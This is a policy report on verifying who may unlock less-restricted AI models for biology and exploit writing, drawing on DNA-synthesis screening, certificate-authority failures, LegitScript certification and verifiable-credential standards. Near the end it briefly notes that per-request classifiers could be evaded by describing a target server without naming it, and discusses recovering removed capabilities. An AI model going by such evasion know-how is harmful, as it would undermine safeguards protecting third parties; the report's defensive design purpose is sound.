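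The design has other limits, which Feldman and colleagues acknowledge. It does nothing about models that anyone can download. A hostile government could set up a front institution. A scientist with a real job could also use a model legitimately while slowly collecting what they need for an attack, and their employer might still vouch for them, as Bruce Ivins's employer presumably would have for him.

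### NTI's four risk levels

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, published a different framework in January 2026. It covers specialised AI tools trained on biological data, and it asks whoever runs a tool to check the users. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, sort these tools into four risk levels and set requirements for each:

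| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
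| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

A user must have a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group to count as identifiable and legitimate. To establish a reason for access, the tool's operator also verifies the user's identity more carefully, for instance with a video call or government ID, and looks for evidence, such as publications, that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, the operator also checks documents such as a grant and may contact a colleague who knows the plans.

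Hosted tools get easier terms because the operator can monitor their use and keep the safeguards in place. A user who downloads the full model can remove its safeguards and share the model with others, and the developer can't take it back. Hosting also helps honest users who lack the computers or expertise to run a model themselves.

But users can still keep a hosted model's answers, so a provider of a powerful hosted model should be cautious about skipping the project check, even where NTI's table would allow it. When a customer orders a sequence related to a pathogen, DNA companies often check more than any of NTI's levels require, and may ask for a biosafety officer's signature. They have more reason to because they ship physical material, but the signature would be just as useful to an AI provider.

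An affiliation counts in the user's favour in both designs, but its weight differs. Feldman and colleagues let a trusted institution decide, whereas Carter and Butchello treat affiliation as evidence and would sometimes accept a reasonable explanation from someone who lacks the usual proof. NTI's approach is more flexible but makes more work for the operator.

Carter and Butchello used six case studies to learn how much work it takes to restrict access to biological tools or data. The organisations they studied had either done this or were considering it. Small organisations worried about staff time, legal fees and the cost of hosting. One small foundation had avoided formal checks because it mostly dealt with people it already knew. US national laboratories had the staff and computers they needed. One of them provides a form of hosted access by running a detailed epidemic model for federal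 agencies and briefing them on the results. This works, but the model's computing needs limit how often the laboratory can run it, and few journals will publish results from a model that outsiders can't examine.

University scientists may also have little reason to restrict their tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, notes that these committees reward openly released software. Most would not give similar credit for a tool with controlled access, which someone also has to keep paying to host.

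### What DNA companies have learned about checking customers

DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order, so they already have to judge whether a stranger at a research institution has a good reason for a request. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, recent policies broadly agree that a company should verify every customer's identity. If an order includes a "sequence of concern", which could help someone build a dangerous agent, the company should also verify that the customer and the intended use are legitimate.

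In practice, screening has been much worse. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 companies. The buyer used a false identity and had no ties to influenza research. Thirty-six of the companies shipped the fragments, according to Esvelt's (2024) testimony to a US Senate committee, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus* quotes the team as saying it tested screening practices as of October 2023.

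Neither the researchers nor the companies broke any law. Esvelt told the senators that the industry's trade group had asked Congress for regulation. Its members don't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, he said, but nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. AI providers lack the same information.

Two of the 38 companies, or about 5%, did not ship this particular order, a figure closer to a detection rate than a fraud rate. It doesn't measure the customer check alone, because a company that failed to recognise the sequence would have had little reason to investigate the buyer.

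IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) describes the study's method as hotly debated, but says that unpublished studies support the general conclusion that screening is inadequate. Outsiders can't check those unpublished results. The paper's authors helped with one of the studies and work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects and also paid for NTI's framework.

IFP also reports that a 2024 US framework let DNA companies self-certify that they screened orders, and that later tests found some of them screened badly. A provider that only asks universities to promise that they vet researchers should expect some of them to vet badly too, and could use covert test applications to check.

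Companies have a commercial reason to neglect these checks. Screening costs them money but mostly benefits the public, and investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker. Universities have much the same reason to vouch carelessly, because somebody else would probably suffer the harm. "Know Your Scientist" includes penalties meant to correct this, but they can work only if the provider can trace misuse to a user and is willing to punish the institution.

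In voluntary monthly tests by NIST, the US standards agency, the median company correctly flagged 96.75% of dangerous sequences as of July 2026. These tests do not cover customer checks, and companies that volunteer may perform better than those that don't.

Checking customers is also getting cheaper. In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) gave five AI models profiles of life scientists from around the world and compared their work with an expert's. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to publication and sanctions databases, was 90.2% accurate in deciding what to flag, compared with 89.0% for the expert. With only 41 cases, the study could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. It also provides little evidence of how well either would catch a skilled impostor.

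IFP puts the cost of checking a customer's affiliation at $1.18 with AI, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer. On a typical order of $70 to $210, a human check adds 7% to 20% to the price, and an AI-assisted one adds less than 2%. An AI provider could spread the cost over months of use, so cost is a poor reason not to check affiliations.

Even a perfect affiliation check would not rule out misuse because, as *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes, a malicious customer may work at a legitimate institution. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that some suspect requests came through a platform whose users included virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Government licences for DNA buyers would be stricter than company checks, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*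 warns that they would severely restrict the market.

### When the university doesn't answer

Feldman and colleagues expect vouching to cause little friction because researchers already get institutional approval for grants and laboratory work. That depends on the university having someone authorized to vouch for them.

In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) studied what happens between a provider's offer of access and a university's permission to use it, a period she calls the authorisation gap.

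 It can consist of a delay, an extra approval, or the lack of anyone responsible for deciding.

Lavinda examined the public terms of ten programmes that offer AI models or computing power to academics, using two separate AI-assisted readings of each. Most concern ordinary access rather than unlocked access. Nine of the ten stated who could apply. The terms were much vaguer about what came next:

| What the public terms left out | Programmes, of ten |
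|---|---|
| How long access lasts | 6 |
| Any measure of use or results | 7 |
| Who is liable or accountable for use | 5 or 7, depending on the reading |
| A clear route to the intended use without further action by the institution | 8 or 9, depending on the reading |

The last row includes unclear cases, and the two readings classified only five of the ten programmes the same way on that point, so the row doesn't show that eight or nine programmes actually leave researchers stuck. Lavinda had also expected to find many hidden requirements for institutions, but found only three.

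One programme in the sample, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, is more specific. Its approvals last a year, or about six months for high-risk use, and on both readings its terms share accountability between the parties. An expiry date is useful because people change jobs, and an institution can't vouch for someone who has left.

Lavinda also tracked a request they had made as a scientist at an American university. A provider had awarded the research team a workspace with 25 seats, but university policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked for permission to use the workspace with public or unrestricted scientific information. The system created a ticket, but the university had given no substantive answer 18 days later, and it still had not replied when Lavinda published the study.

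One case can't show how common such delays are, and someone may have been working on the request out of sight. But the request was only to use an ordinary product with harmless data. A university that can't answer that in 18 days is unlikely to judge quickly whether a virologist should have a model with fewer safeguards. Before relying on an institution to vouch, a provider should ask who makes the decision, how long it takes and where a researcher can appeal. It should also measure how long approved researchers wait before they first use the model, as Lavinda recommends.

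### Biologists without a strong institution

Feldman and colleagues see little reason for people with no affiliation to use tools that could design a pandemic virus. Most designs need laboratory work before they are useful, and that usually requires an institution. This is a strong reason to require an affiliation for the most dangerous tools, but a weaker one for everyday analysis, which a consultant or a scientist between jobs can do on a laptop.

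Sponsorship is supposed to help these people, but the sponsor takes on work and risk and may get nothing in return. Many universities would probably refuse for that reason alone. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a refusal is itself a sign of risk. A provider should be very careful with that inference, because the university's lawyers may just have been cautious.

Biologists at small companies have an institution, but often not one that a provider would recognise. A start-up with five employees may have no biosafety committee, no federal grants and no compliance record. NTI's approach suits such a company better because the operator can look at its website, call the founder and ask about the project. This takes more time than checking a list of trusted universities, but AI-assisted screening could do some of the searching.

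The people Carter and Butchello interviewed were concerned about researchers in poorer countries, because tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions. Several wanted flexible criteria to make up for this, and one wanted a person to judge the evidence instead of leaving it to automated checks. Hosted tools would help researchers who can't afford the computers to run them, but only if the price is low and the operator accepts their credentials. If a provider used US federal funding as a sign of trust, as Feldman and colleagues suggest it might, it would favour American institutions over equally careful ones in Kenya or Peru.

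Who runs the checks can also affect which scientists take part. Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some foreign scientists might be unable or unwilling to use a platform run by the US government. One interviewee said that some scientists hesitate to identify themselves at all because they fear their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

Research funders could vouch for some of the people whom universities and registers miss. Carter and Butchello suggest building access platforms around a shared funder or collaboration, and note that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations has committed to such a platform for its own tools. A vaccine researcher at a little-known laboratory may have a grant from an international funder that has already read the project plan and checked who will do the work. The funder could confirm the project and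 who is working on it to a provider, though it would also have to say when the grant ends.

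## Private certifiers that technology platforms already rely on

Some technology companies have relied on outside certifiers for years, although most universities and funders have never vouched for users of an AI model. Browser makers let certificate authorities vouch for websites, and Google requires American addiction clinics to be certified by a company called LegitScript before they run Google ads. In both cases the applicant usually pays the certifier, and the technology company decides which certifiers to accept.

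### How a browser decides to trust a website

A certificate authority is an organisation that issues digital certificates to websites. Suppose the administrator with the suspect mail server wants one for mail.example.com. The authority sets a task that only someone in control of that address should be able to do, such as publishing a given code in the domain's settings. Once the task is done, the authority signs the certificate, a file that ties the address to a cryptographic key on the server.

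When an employee opens the company's webmail, the browser checks the certificate's signature, address and expiry date, and confirms that the server has the key. It accepts the signature if the authority that made it is on a list that comes with the browser or operating system. Browsers can accept certificates automatically on a very large scale because their makers vet the authorities and never look at the individual sites.

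A website's owner pays the certificate authority, unless it uses a free one such as Let's Encrypt. The site's visitors rely on the certificate, but they don't choose the authority and have usually never heard of it.

One careless authority endangers every site because browsers generally accept a certificate for any address from any authority on the list. Even if Google gets its certificates from a careful authority, its users are at risk if another authority gives a thief a certificate for google.com.

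A certificate also doesn't show that the site's owner is honest, since a fraudster can get a genuine one for an address they registered. But the test of control could be useful to an AI provider. Before unlocking exploit writing, the provider could ask the administrator to publish a code in the settings for mail.example.com, which an outsider normally couldn't do. The test wouldn't show that the employer had approved the work, and an intruder who had already taken over the settings would pass it.

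### DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for government services. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* dates the first traces of the intrusion to 17 June. The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July, and investigators eventually found 531, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*.

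One of the false certificates was for Google, and it let the attacker pose as Google to any browser that trusted DigiNotar, as Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* explains. The resulting attack affected users at 298,140 internet addresses, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar had noticed the intrusion in July and revoked some certificates, but it did not warn the public. The Google certificate became public knowledge on 29 August, according to Fox-IT's *Interim Report*, 50 days after the intruder issued the first false certificate.

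De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)* notes that browser makers could not block only the false certificates because nobody could identify them all. They blocked every certificate DigiNotar had issued, including those of honest customers, and the company went bankrupt in September 2011.

Symantec was a much larger authority, and its failures did not involve an intruder. *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (Böck, 2017) reported that Symantec had issued several certificates for domains whose owners had not requested them. The researcher Andrew Ayer found them in public logs in January 2017. According to gHacks' *Google*, Google concluded that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without the necessary oversight and had known about the weaknesses.

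Google first proposed gradual sanctions. Each new version of Chrome would have lowered the maximum age of the Symantec certificates it accepted, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. After months of public debate, the two sides settled on a different plan, which Google set out in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Symantec would move its certificate work to independently run systems, and Chrome would then stop trusting the old ones. When Google announced this plan, Symantec had already sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a rival authority, as The SSL Store's *Official* (2017) reported.

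Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* shows that Chrome stopped trusting the riskiest certificates first, those issued before June 2016. Chrome 70 stopped trusting the rest in October 2018, about 19 months after Google's first proposal.

Google stopped trusting Entrust's certificates because of how the company handled its mistakes. DigiCert (2024), a competitor of Entrust, points out that an authority that breaks the rules has to explain publicly what happened and revoke the affected certificates. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Google complained of six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. According to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*, Entrust's first public report on its failures had disappointed Google, but Google gave the company another chance.

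Google announced on 27 June 2024 that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, and later set 12 November as the start date. Entrust's customers could keep using the certificates they already had, and they had four and a half months to find another certificate authority.

Browser makers acted against DigiNotar within days because an attack was under way. Cutting off Symantec that fast would have broken many ordinary websites. The delay with Symantec was sensible, but it shows that an issuer with enough customers is hard to punish quickly. Before accepting an issuer, a provider should therefore decide how it would stop accepting that issuer's credentials and what would happen to people who already hold them.

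### Which remedies would work for people

The web's first remedy is a set of minimum requirements that certificate authorities and browser makers agree on through the CA/Browser Forum. Browser makers can also add their own. Professional certifiers could do the same with little difficulty. They might agree, for example, to check every candidate's identity and to tell providers about serious disciplinary action within a day. DigiNotar's failure to disclose its breach in July 2011 is a good argument for prompt reporting.

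Certificate authorities must also pay for regular outside audits and pass them. DigiNotar had passed audits before the break-in, so passing is weak evidence that an authority will withstand a later attack, though audits are better at finding sloppy routines. Auditors can check a certifier of people without exposing anyone by examining a random sample of files in confidence.

Public logs are harder to adapt. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, new certificates go into public logs designed to reveal any attempt to remove or change an entry. Since 2018, Chrome has required proof of logging for newly issued certificates. A company can watch the logs for its own address and find a false certificate soon after it is issued. With such a system in 2011, Google might have learned of DigiNotar's false certificate in July instead of late August.

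A public log of people would list everyone with access to exploit writing or virus design, and that list would be very useful to criminals and foreign intelligence services. Some scientists in NTI's case studies already feared being identified. A certifier could replace each name with a random number and privately notify the person whenever it issued a credential in their name. Outsiders would then see how many credentials the certifier issued and revoked, but not who holds them. OffSec's policy and CREST's code don't include these figures.

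Even then, the log would be better at exposing impersonation than at exposing certifiers who carelessly pass unqualified people. Google knows at once that a certificate for google.com is false if it didn't request one. A tester would also notice a credential that someone else had obtained in their name. But a candidate who cheated on the exam or a nurse who bought a diploma would have no reason to complain about the entry.

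Short certificate lifetimes limit the damage from an unnoticed mistake. The maximum life of a new website certificate fell to 200 days in March 2026 and is due to fall to 47 days in March 2029. Such frequent renewal is feasible because software can do it automatically. Retaking a 24-hour professional examination every 47 days would be impractical, but a certifier could examine people every three years and confirm much more often that they remain in good standing.

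The last remedy is removal of the issuer, which depends on how much the issuer needs the relying party.

### Why Google turned to LegitScript

In September 2017 Google stopped running most American ads for addiction treatment. The Intercept (2017) traced the decision to an exposé in The Verge a week earlier. People who searched for help were calling hotlines that seemed independent but belonged to treatment companies, and the staff pushed callers towards those companies' clinics, suitable or not. Clinics might pay Google $70 for one click on an ad, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google to limit addiction treatment ads*, because a single patient could bring in tens of thousands of dollars.

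The ban also stopped honest clinics from advertising. Search Engine Land's *Google partners with LegitScript to certify addiction treatment center advertisers* (2018) reported that Google had removed all rehab ads in the United States and Britain by January 2018. Google then required American advertisers to get a certificate from LegitScript before applying to Google for a second approval (*Healthcare*, 2018). Ads resumed that summer after nearly a year (Reisinger, *Google Allows Rehab Ads After Nearly Year-Long Ban*, 2018). By then LegitScript had certified just over 100 providers, according to Scorpion's *A Recap on Google's April 2018 Announcement on Addiction Treatment Ads*. Meta, Microsoft and Nextdoor now rely on the same certificate.

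### Checks, fees and renewal

LegitScript's *Advertise Your Addiction Treatment Business with Confidence* lists 16 standards. A clinic must be licensed for the services it offers and show that its clinical staff have training in addiction treatment. It must disclose past violations by the business or its key staff, and any litigation from the past ten years. Its website must show its real address and real photographs of the premises. It may not own or work with a lead generator, which is a business that finds patients and sells their details to clinics. It generally may not offer to pay patients' travel costs.

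These checks cover more of the applicant's conduct than a security examination does. LegitScript looks at who owns the business, how it finds customers and what regulators have said about it. An AI provider would want to know similar things about a small testing firm. But LegitScript relies partly on what applicants disclose, as the Army's screeners did with Bruce Ivins. It also has wide discretion and can reject a clinic whose practices pose a "reputational risk" to LegitScript itself.

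A clinic with one site pays $1,595 to apply, which LegitScript keeps if it rejects the application, and $3,095 a year once certified. The first year costs $4,690, 57% more than the $2,990 in LegitScript's *Addiction Treatment Certification* (2018). A small practice with up to three practitioners pays $1,605 in its first year, and some non-profits can get a waiver. A clinic that was paying $70 per ad click would have spent $4,690 on 67 clicks, but a charity that hardly advertises would find the fees harder to justify.

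*LegitScript tops 10,000 certified websites as health ad gatekeeper* (Rijo, 2026) reports that LegitScript monitors certified businesses between renewals for changes in their licences, websites and operations, and for action by regulators. The 10,000 certified websites span all of LegitScript's programmes. The company did not say how many others had lost their certification, so outsiders can't tell whether the monitoring often leads to a withdrawal.

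### Whom the rule keeps out

Some applicants can't qualify for LegitScript certification however well they behave. LegitScript does not certify referral agencies, and it certifies sober homes, where people in recovery live together, only if they offer licensed clinical services. Excluding referral agencies directly addresses the abuse that led to the rule, but excluding sober homes that lack clinical services shuts out careful operators as well as bad ones.

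The rule can also affect businesses it isn't aimed at. A 2022 thread on Google's help forum discussed a counselling business that had run into the addiction rule. One user warned that once the system had flagged an account, it might keep requiring certification even if the ads led to a separate page about marriage counselling, though one thread doesn't show how often this happens.

### What the rule achieved and what got past it

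LegitScript's own evidence of success is the price of advertising. Its brochure *Addiction Treatment Certification* (2025) compares the cost of a click on Google before and after the rule:

| Search term | 2017 | 2021 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Drug Rehab" | $38.71 | $19.44 | 50% |
| "Alcohol Detox" | $39.19 | $32.99 | 16% |
| "Rehab Near Me" | $29.61 | $21.63 | 27% |

LegitScript attributes the fall in ad prices to the removal of predatory advertisers. But auction prices usually fall when there are fewer bidders, whether the missing bidders were predatory or were honest clinics that couldn't afford the certificate. The pandemic and many other changes between 2017 and 2021 could also have affected prices. The figures don't show whether patients found better treatment, which was the purpose of the rule.

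Misleading ads still appeared. In June 2025 the operators of Evoke Wellness, a Florida clinic, agreed to pay $1.9 million to settle FTC allegations that its Google ads had impersonated other clinics. The FTC alleged that at least 68,510 misleading ads ran between 2021 and 2023 and produced at least 3,500 calls from people seeking treatment, according to the HIPAA Journal.

That same month, the FTC sued Mercury Marketing, a lead generator, and several related businesses. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that callers who wanted a particular clinic reached another clinic's sales team. One of Mercury's many campaigns led to nearly 29,000 calls in 16 months. In one conversation, a man who had already arranged a place near home was pressed to fly to California. He gave up and said he would spend his money on drugs. The FTC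 listed the case as pending in April 2026, so these are still allegations.

Neither the complaint nor the announcement of the Evoke settlement mentions LegitScript, so the cases don't show whether it certified a business it should have refused or the ads ran without its approval. Either way, years after the rule took effect, businesses were allegedly doing what it was meant to prevent. LegitScript's standards ban both lead generators and the use of other businesses' names in ads.

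The FTC also says that an ad from July 2024 was false even though Google had verified the advertiser's identity.

### When applicants can choose their certifier

Applicants who can choose among certifiers have a reason to pick the most lenient one. Browsers treat ordinary certificates the same way whether the authority that issued them is strict or lax, so most site owners choose an authority by price and convenience. An authority that spends more on checking raises its costs for little benefit, unless browser makers force its competitors to check as well.

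Google avoided this in addiction treatment by recognising only LegitScript. But a clinic that LegitScript refuses has no other certifier to apply to, and a sole certifier has little competitive pressure to keep its fees low or its queue short. Rijo (2026) reported in *Telemedicine applications to ad certifier LegitScript jump 101% in a year* that applications to LegitScript's separate telemedicine programme rose 101% in a year, while certifications rose only 80%. A longer queue, stricter reviews or weaker applicants could explain the gap.

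Rijo (2026) reports in *Telemedicine advertisers gain a second Google ads certifier in 3 countries* that Google will accept a second certifier for telemedicine companies in the United States, Britain and Canada. The new certifier, the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, charges $1,075 a website. It represents state regulators, so it may have less reason than a start-up to win business by being lenient.

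A second certifier makes false approvals more likely even if it is as strict as the first. Suppose each of two certifiers refuses 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 20% of legitimate ones. If applicants can try both, and the certifiers make their mistakes independently, the share of malicious applicants who get a certificate rises from 10% to 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The share of legitimate applicants who can't get one falls from 20% to 4%. If the second certifier refuses only 60% of malicious applicants, the share of malicious applicants who get a certificate rises to 46%.

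Both effects would be smaller in practice, because two certifiers that look at the same documents will make many of the same mistakes. A provider could reduce the harm further by requiring applicants to declare earlier refusals and letting certifiers ask each other the reasons. It could then accept two or three certifiers for everyday security work and perhaps only one for the most dangerous biology.

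Audits have a similar weakness, because a certifier that pays its auditor can look for an undemanding one. Sexton has the same worry about AI companies paying for their own verification. A provider could choose the auditor itself, or let the certifier choose but pick the sample of files and receive the full report. The provider should also be willing to reject an auditor whose clients keep failing in ways the audits missed.

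### How much power a provider would have over an issuer

Browser makers can discipline certificate authorities because a public website certificate is almost useless if major browsers reject it. LegitScript depends on the big platforms in much the same way, but most of the issuers an AI provider might use do not. People take the OSCP mainly to get jobs, so OffSec would lose few customers if Anthropic stopped accepting it. If Anthropic stopped accepting a university's credentials, the university's biologists might complain, but its budget would barely change.

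Providers would have more power if they acted together, as browser makers did over Symantec. They could publish common requirements for issuers and investigate failures publicly. They would need legal advice first, because competitors who jointly refuse to deal with a certifier may break competition law.

The threat of removal also has to be credible. If a provider accepts only one certifier and 5,000 users depend on it, dropping that certifier would lock them all out, so the provider will probably tolerate many failures before doing so. Accepting a second certifier makes the threat more credible, though it also adds false approvals.

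A penalty like the one Entrust received, which spared existing certificates, would suit a certifier that kept poor records. But if the certifier had approved dangerous people, that penalty would let them keep their access until their credentials expired. The provider would have to recheck existing holders, starting with those who can use the most powerful models, much as Chrome dealt first with Symantec's riskiest certificates.

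### The work that stays with the provider

A clinic certified by LegitScript still needs Google's approval, and Google also reviews its ads. Under its *Addiction services* policy, Google gives at least seven days' warning before suspending an account for a violation, and advertisers can appeal its decisions about ads. A week's notice is reasonable for a clinic with a badly worded ad, but if an account may be producing exploits for a thief, an AI provider would need to suspend it first and hear the appeal quickly afterwards.

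An AI provider that accepted outside certificates would still have to identify its users, monitor their requests and hear complaints from people it had cut off. When it found misuse, it would also need to tell the certifier, which might otherwise keep vouching for that person to other companies.

A provider that earns more when an approved customer uses its service more has a reason to be slow to investigate that customer. The FTC alleges that Mercury Marketing paid Google at least $18.9 million for ads in 2021 and 2022. Google is not a defendant, and the payments don't show that it deliberately ignored the problem. AI providers also charge for use, so the staff who decide whether to suspend an account should not report to the people who sell access.

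## How a provider could connect outside credentials to a model

Browsers check website certificates automatically, and technical standards now let software check people's credentials in much the same way. No AI provider appears to use these standards to unlock a model yet, so this section explains them using fictional people and organisations. The administrator with the suspect mail server has hired a firm, Harbour Testing, which assigns the job to Grace Mensah, one of its penetration testers. Mensah has applied for a certificate from the Testers' Register, a professional body.

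### The tester gets a signed credential

The register starts with identity proofing. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the official US guidance, treat this separately from the security of later logins because a service can be strict about one and careless about the other. NIST says the latest revision adds protections against deepfakes. The register checks Mensah's passport in person, gives her a practical examination, and sends the credential to her wallet, an app that stores it on her phone.

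Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, set out a common format for such a credential. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, adopted it in May 2025. Mensah's credential might contain these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The Testers' Register |
| Subject | Grace Mensah, born 14 May 1991 |
| Identity check | Passport, in person, 5 January 2027 |
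| Skill | Network penetration testing, practical examination passed 8 January 2027 |
| Valid | 11 January 2027 to 10 January 2028 |
| Holder's key | The public half of a key pair on Mensah's phone |
| Status | Entry 48,213 in the register's revocation list |
| Proof | The register's digital signature |

The register signs the credential with a private key that only it has. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the register issued the credential and that its contents haven't changed. If Mensah altered the expiry date, the check would fail.

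A valid digital signature doesn't make a credential's contents true. The Florida nursing schools could have put valid signatures on the diplomas they sold. Sporny and colleagues leave it to the relying party to decide which issuers to believe about which facts.

The credential leaves out Mensah's employer and the job she is working on because both could change long before January 2028. Harbour Testing can issue a separate one-week credential confirming that it employs her, and the owner of the mail server can issue a similar one for the job.

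### Showing the credential to the provider

*OpenID for Verifiable Presentations 1.0* (Terbu, Lodderstedt and colleagues, 2025) describes how a website requests a credential and a wallet sends it. Mensah opens the provider's application page on her laptop and scans a QR code with her phone. Her wallet fetches the provider's request, which lists the credential fields the provider wants, and prompts her to approve it. If she does, the wallet sends those fields.

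The provider also needs evidence that the credential belongs to Mensah. Terbu and colleagues define three kinds of evidence: control of a private key, a physical feature such as a face, and details such as a name and date of birth that match those on another credential. Control of a key is the easiest for software to check. The provider sends a random number, and the wallet signs it with the private key that matches the public key in the credential. Someone who had copied only the credential couldn't produce the signature, though someone with Mensah's unlocked phone might.

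Mensah can use selective disclosure to hide fields the provider doesn't need, such as her date of birth. In one common method, the register adds a random string to each field, turns the result into a short code called a hash, and signs the hashes. Mensah reveals a field by sending it with its random string. The provider recalculates the hash and checks that it matches the signed one. Without the random string, someone could discover a hidden birthday by hashing every possible date and looking for a match.

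The provider would probably still insist on the user's name, because it has to recognise her if she tries to return after a ban. A pseudonym would protect her privacy better, but a banned user could return under a new one unless the issuer gave each person only one pseudonym per provider.

### When a registry lookup is enough

A much simpler option is to look up Mensah's certificate number on the register's website. Anthropic already prefers links to public registries, and American employers check nurses' licenses in Nursys.

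| | Registry lookup | Signed credential |
|---|---|---|
| Is it genuine? | Yes, if the provider uses the issuer's own site | Yes, if the signature is valid |
| Is the applicant the holder? | Only if a separate identity check matches | Usually, if the applicant controls the key |
| Is it still valid? | As of the registry's last update | As of the last revocation list the provider downloaded |
| What does the issuer learn? | Possibly who is applying, and to which provider | Very little, if everyone follows the standard |
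| What must the issuer build? | A searchable register | A signing system and a revocation list |

Anyone can copy a certificate number from a public register, so the provider has to compare the name on the certificate with the name on a verified identity document. A match may not settle the question if the name is common, but the issuer can resolve doubtful cases by sending a confirmation message to the address it has on file for the certificate holder.

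A lookup is probably enough for a programme that accepts a few certificates and has staff read each application. Signed credentials become more useful as the number of issuers and providers grows. Linking each of 20 issuers separately to each of 5 providers would take 100 connections. With a common format, each of the 25 organisations would have to build only one system, but they would also need to agree on which of the standard's many options to use. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID4VC High Assurance Interoperability Profile 1.0* (2025) is one attempt at such an agreement.

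Credentials that change every week are another good reason to automate. Nobody wants to look up 60 testers by hand every Monday.

### From a certificate to permission for one job

The provider then matches what Mensah has proved to a level of access. It might use these rules:

| What the tester has proved | What the provider unlocks |
|---|---|
| Identity | Malware analysis |
| Identity and skill | Exploit writing for practice machines |
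| Identity, skill, employment and the owner's consent | Exploit writing for the named server until the job ends |

Next, Mensah registers a hardware security key, as OpenAI already requires individuals to do. She should register it in the same session as she presents her credential, because if the provider let her add a key later with only a password, anyone who stole the password could add their own. For the same reason, replacing a lost key should require the wallet again.

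The owner of the mail server signs a permission for mail.example.com that runs from 8 to 12 February 2027, with limits like those in a bug bounty programme's scope. The provider can use the same test as certificate authorities to check that the signer controls the address. On Friday evening, Mensah's access automatically returns to the practice level.

### How the service changes what the model will do

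The provider can apply these limits to each request. Its software looks up the permissions on Mensah's account and sets the classifiers to allow exploit requests for mail.example.com. The provider may also have to send her requests to a different model, because OpenAI's figures show that switching off the outer screening barely changes how a model trained to refuse behaves.

Adjusting safeguards per request is precise but fragile. The model can still write exploits for other servers, so the limit holds only if the classifiers recognise the target. Mensah might evade them by describing a different server without naming it.

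The removable modules developed by Roland and colleagues, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), limit the capability itself. A provider could get similar results by training a separate model for each group of users and leaving out text on subjects that group shouldn't have access to. In their main experiment, producing five versions took five training runs with this filtering and one with GRAM. Four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and having several on at once didn't make the model worse at the subjects it was meant to keep. LoRA, a method that takes less compute and adds small components to a finished model, did about as well with one subject at a time but generally got worse when several components were active together.

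GRAM had its clearest advantage when the training text was poorly labelled, as a real collection of text probably would be. Roland and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text on the subjects it was supposed to lack. A score of 0.60 means the model did as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, so lower is better. With only half of the text labelled, GRAM scored 0.60, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. What the other models learned from unlabelled virology papers had ended up in their shared part. In GRAM, much of it seems to have collected in the virology module anyway.

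Even 0.60 is well above zero, though some of that reflects general skill with language. The score also measures how well a model predicts text, which is only indirect evidence of whether it could help carry out an attack. In the tests of deliberate recovery, the attacker had only about half a million tokens (pieces of words) of the missing material, and Roland and colleagues expect that more would restore part of the capability. They trained each model with 2 billion or more parameters only once, and they don't know how well the separation would hold up under the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

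Modules are also too coarse to replace checks on individual requests. A cybersecurity module could not limit Mensah's help to particular servers, because it would be either on or off for all of them. If it were off, the administrator, who needs to understand the flaw to repair it, might lose useful help. Modules look more promising for biology, where a provider could leave out virology for the great majority of users, though some of that knowledge will overlap with ordinary medicine.

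### Misuse, suspension and revocation

On Wednesday 10 February, the provider's monitoring flags requests from Mensah's account for help attacking a hospital unconnected to her job. The provider immediately suspends her unlocked access, which it can do without asking the register. A reviewer then contacts Mensah and her employer, since a thief might be using her account or she might have mistyped an address. The reviewer concludes that she was attacking the hospital on purpose.

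The provider then reports the misuse to the register. It sends the credential's number, the dates, a description of the requests and the reasons for its conclusion. It leaves out the exploit and the confidential details about Harbour Testing's client. The register suspends the credential the next day, hears Mensah's side, and revokes it in April.

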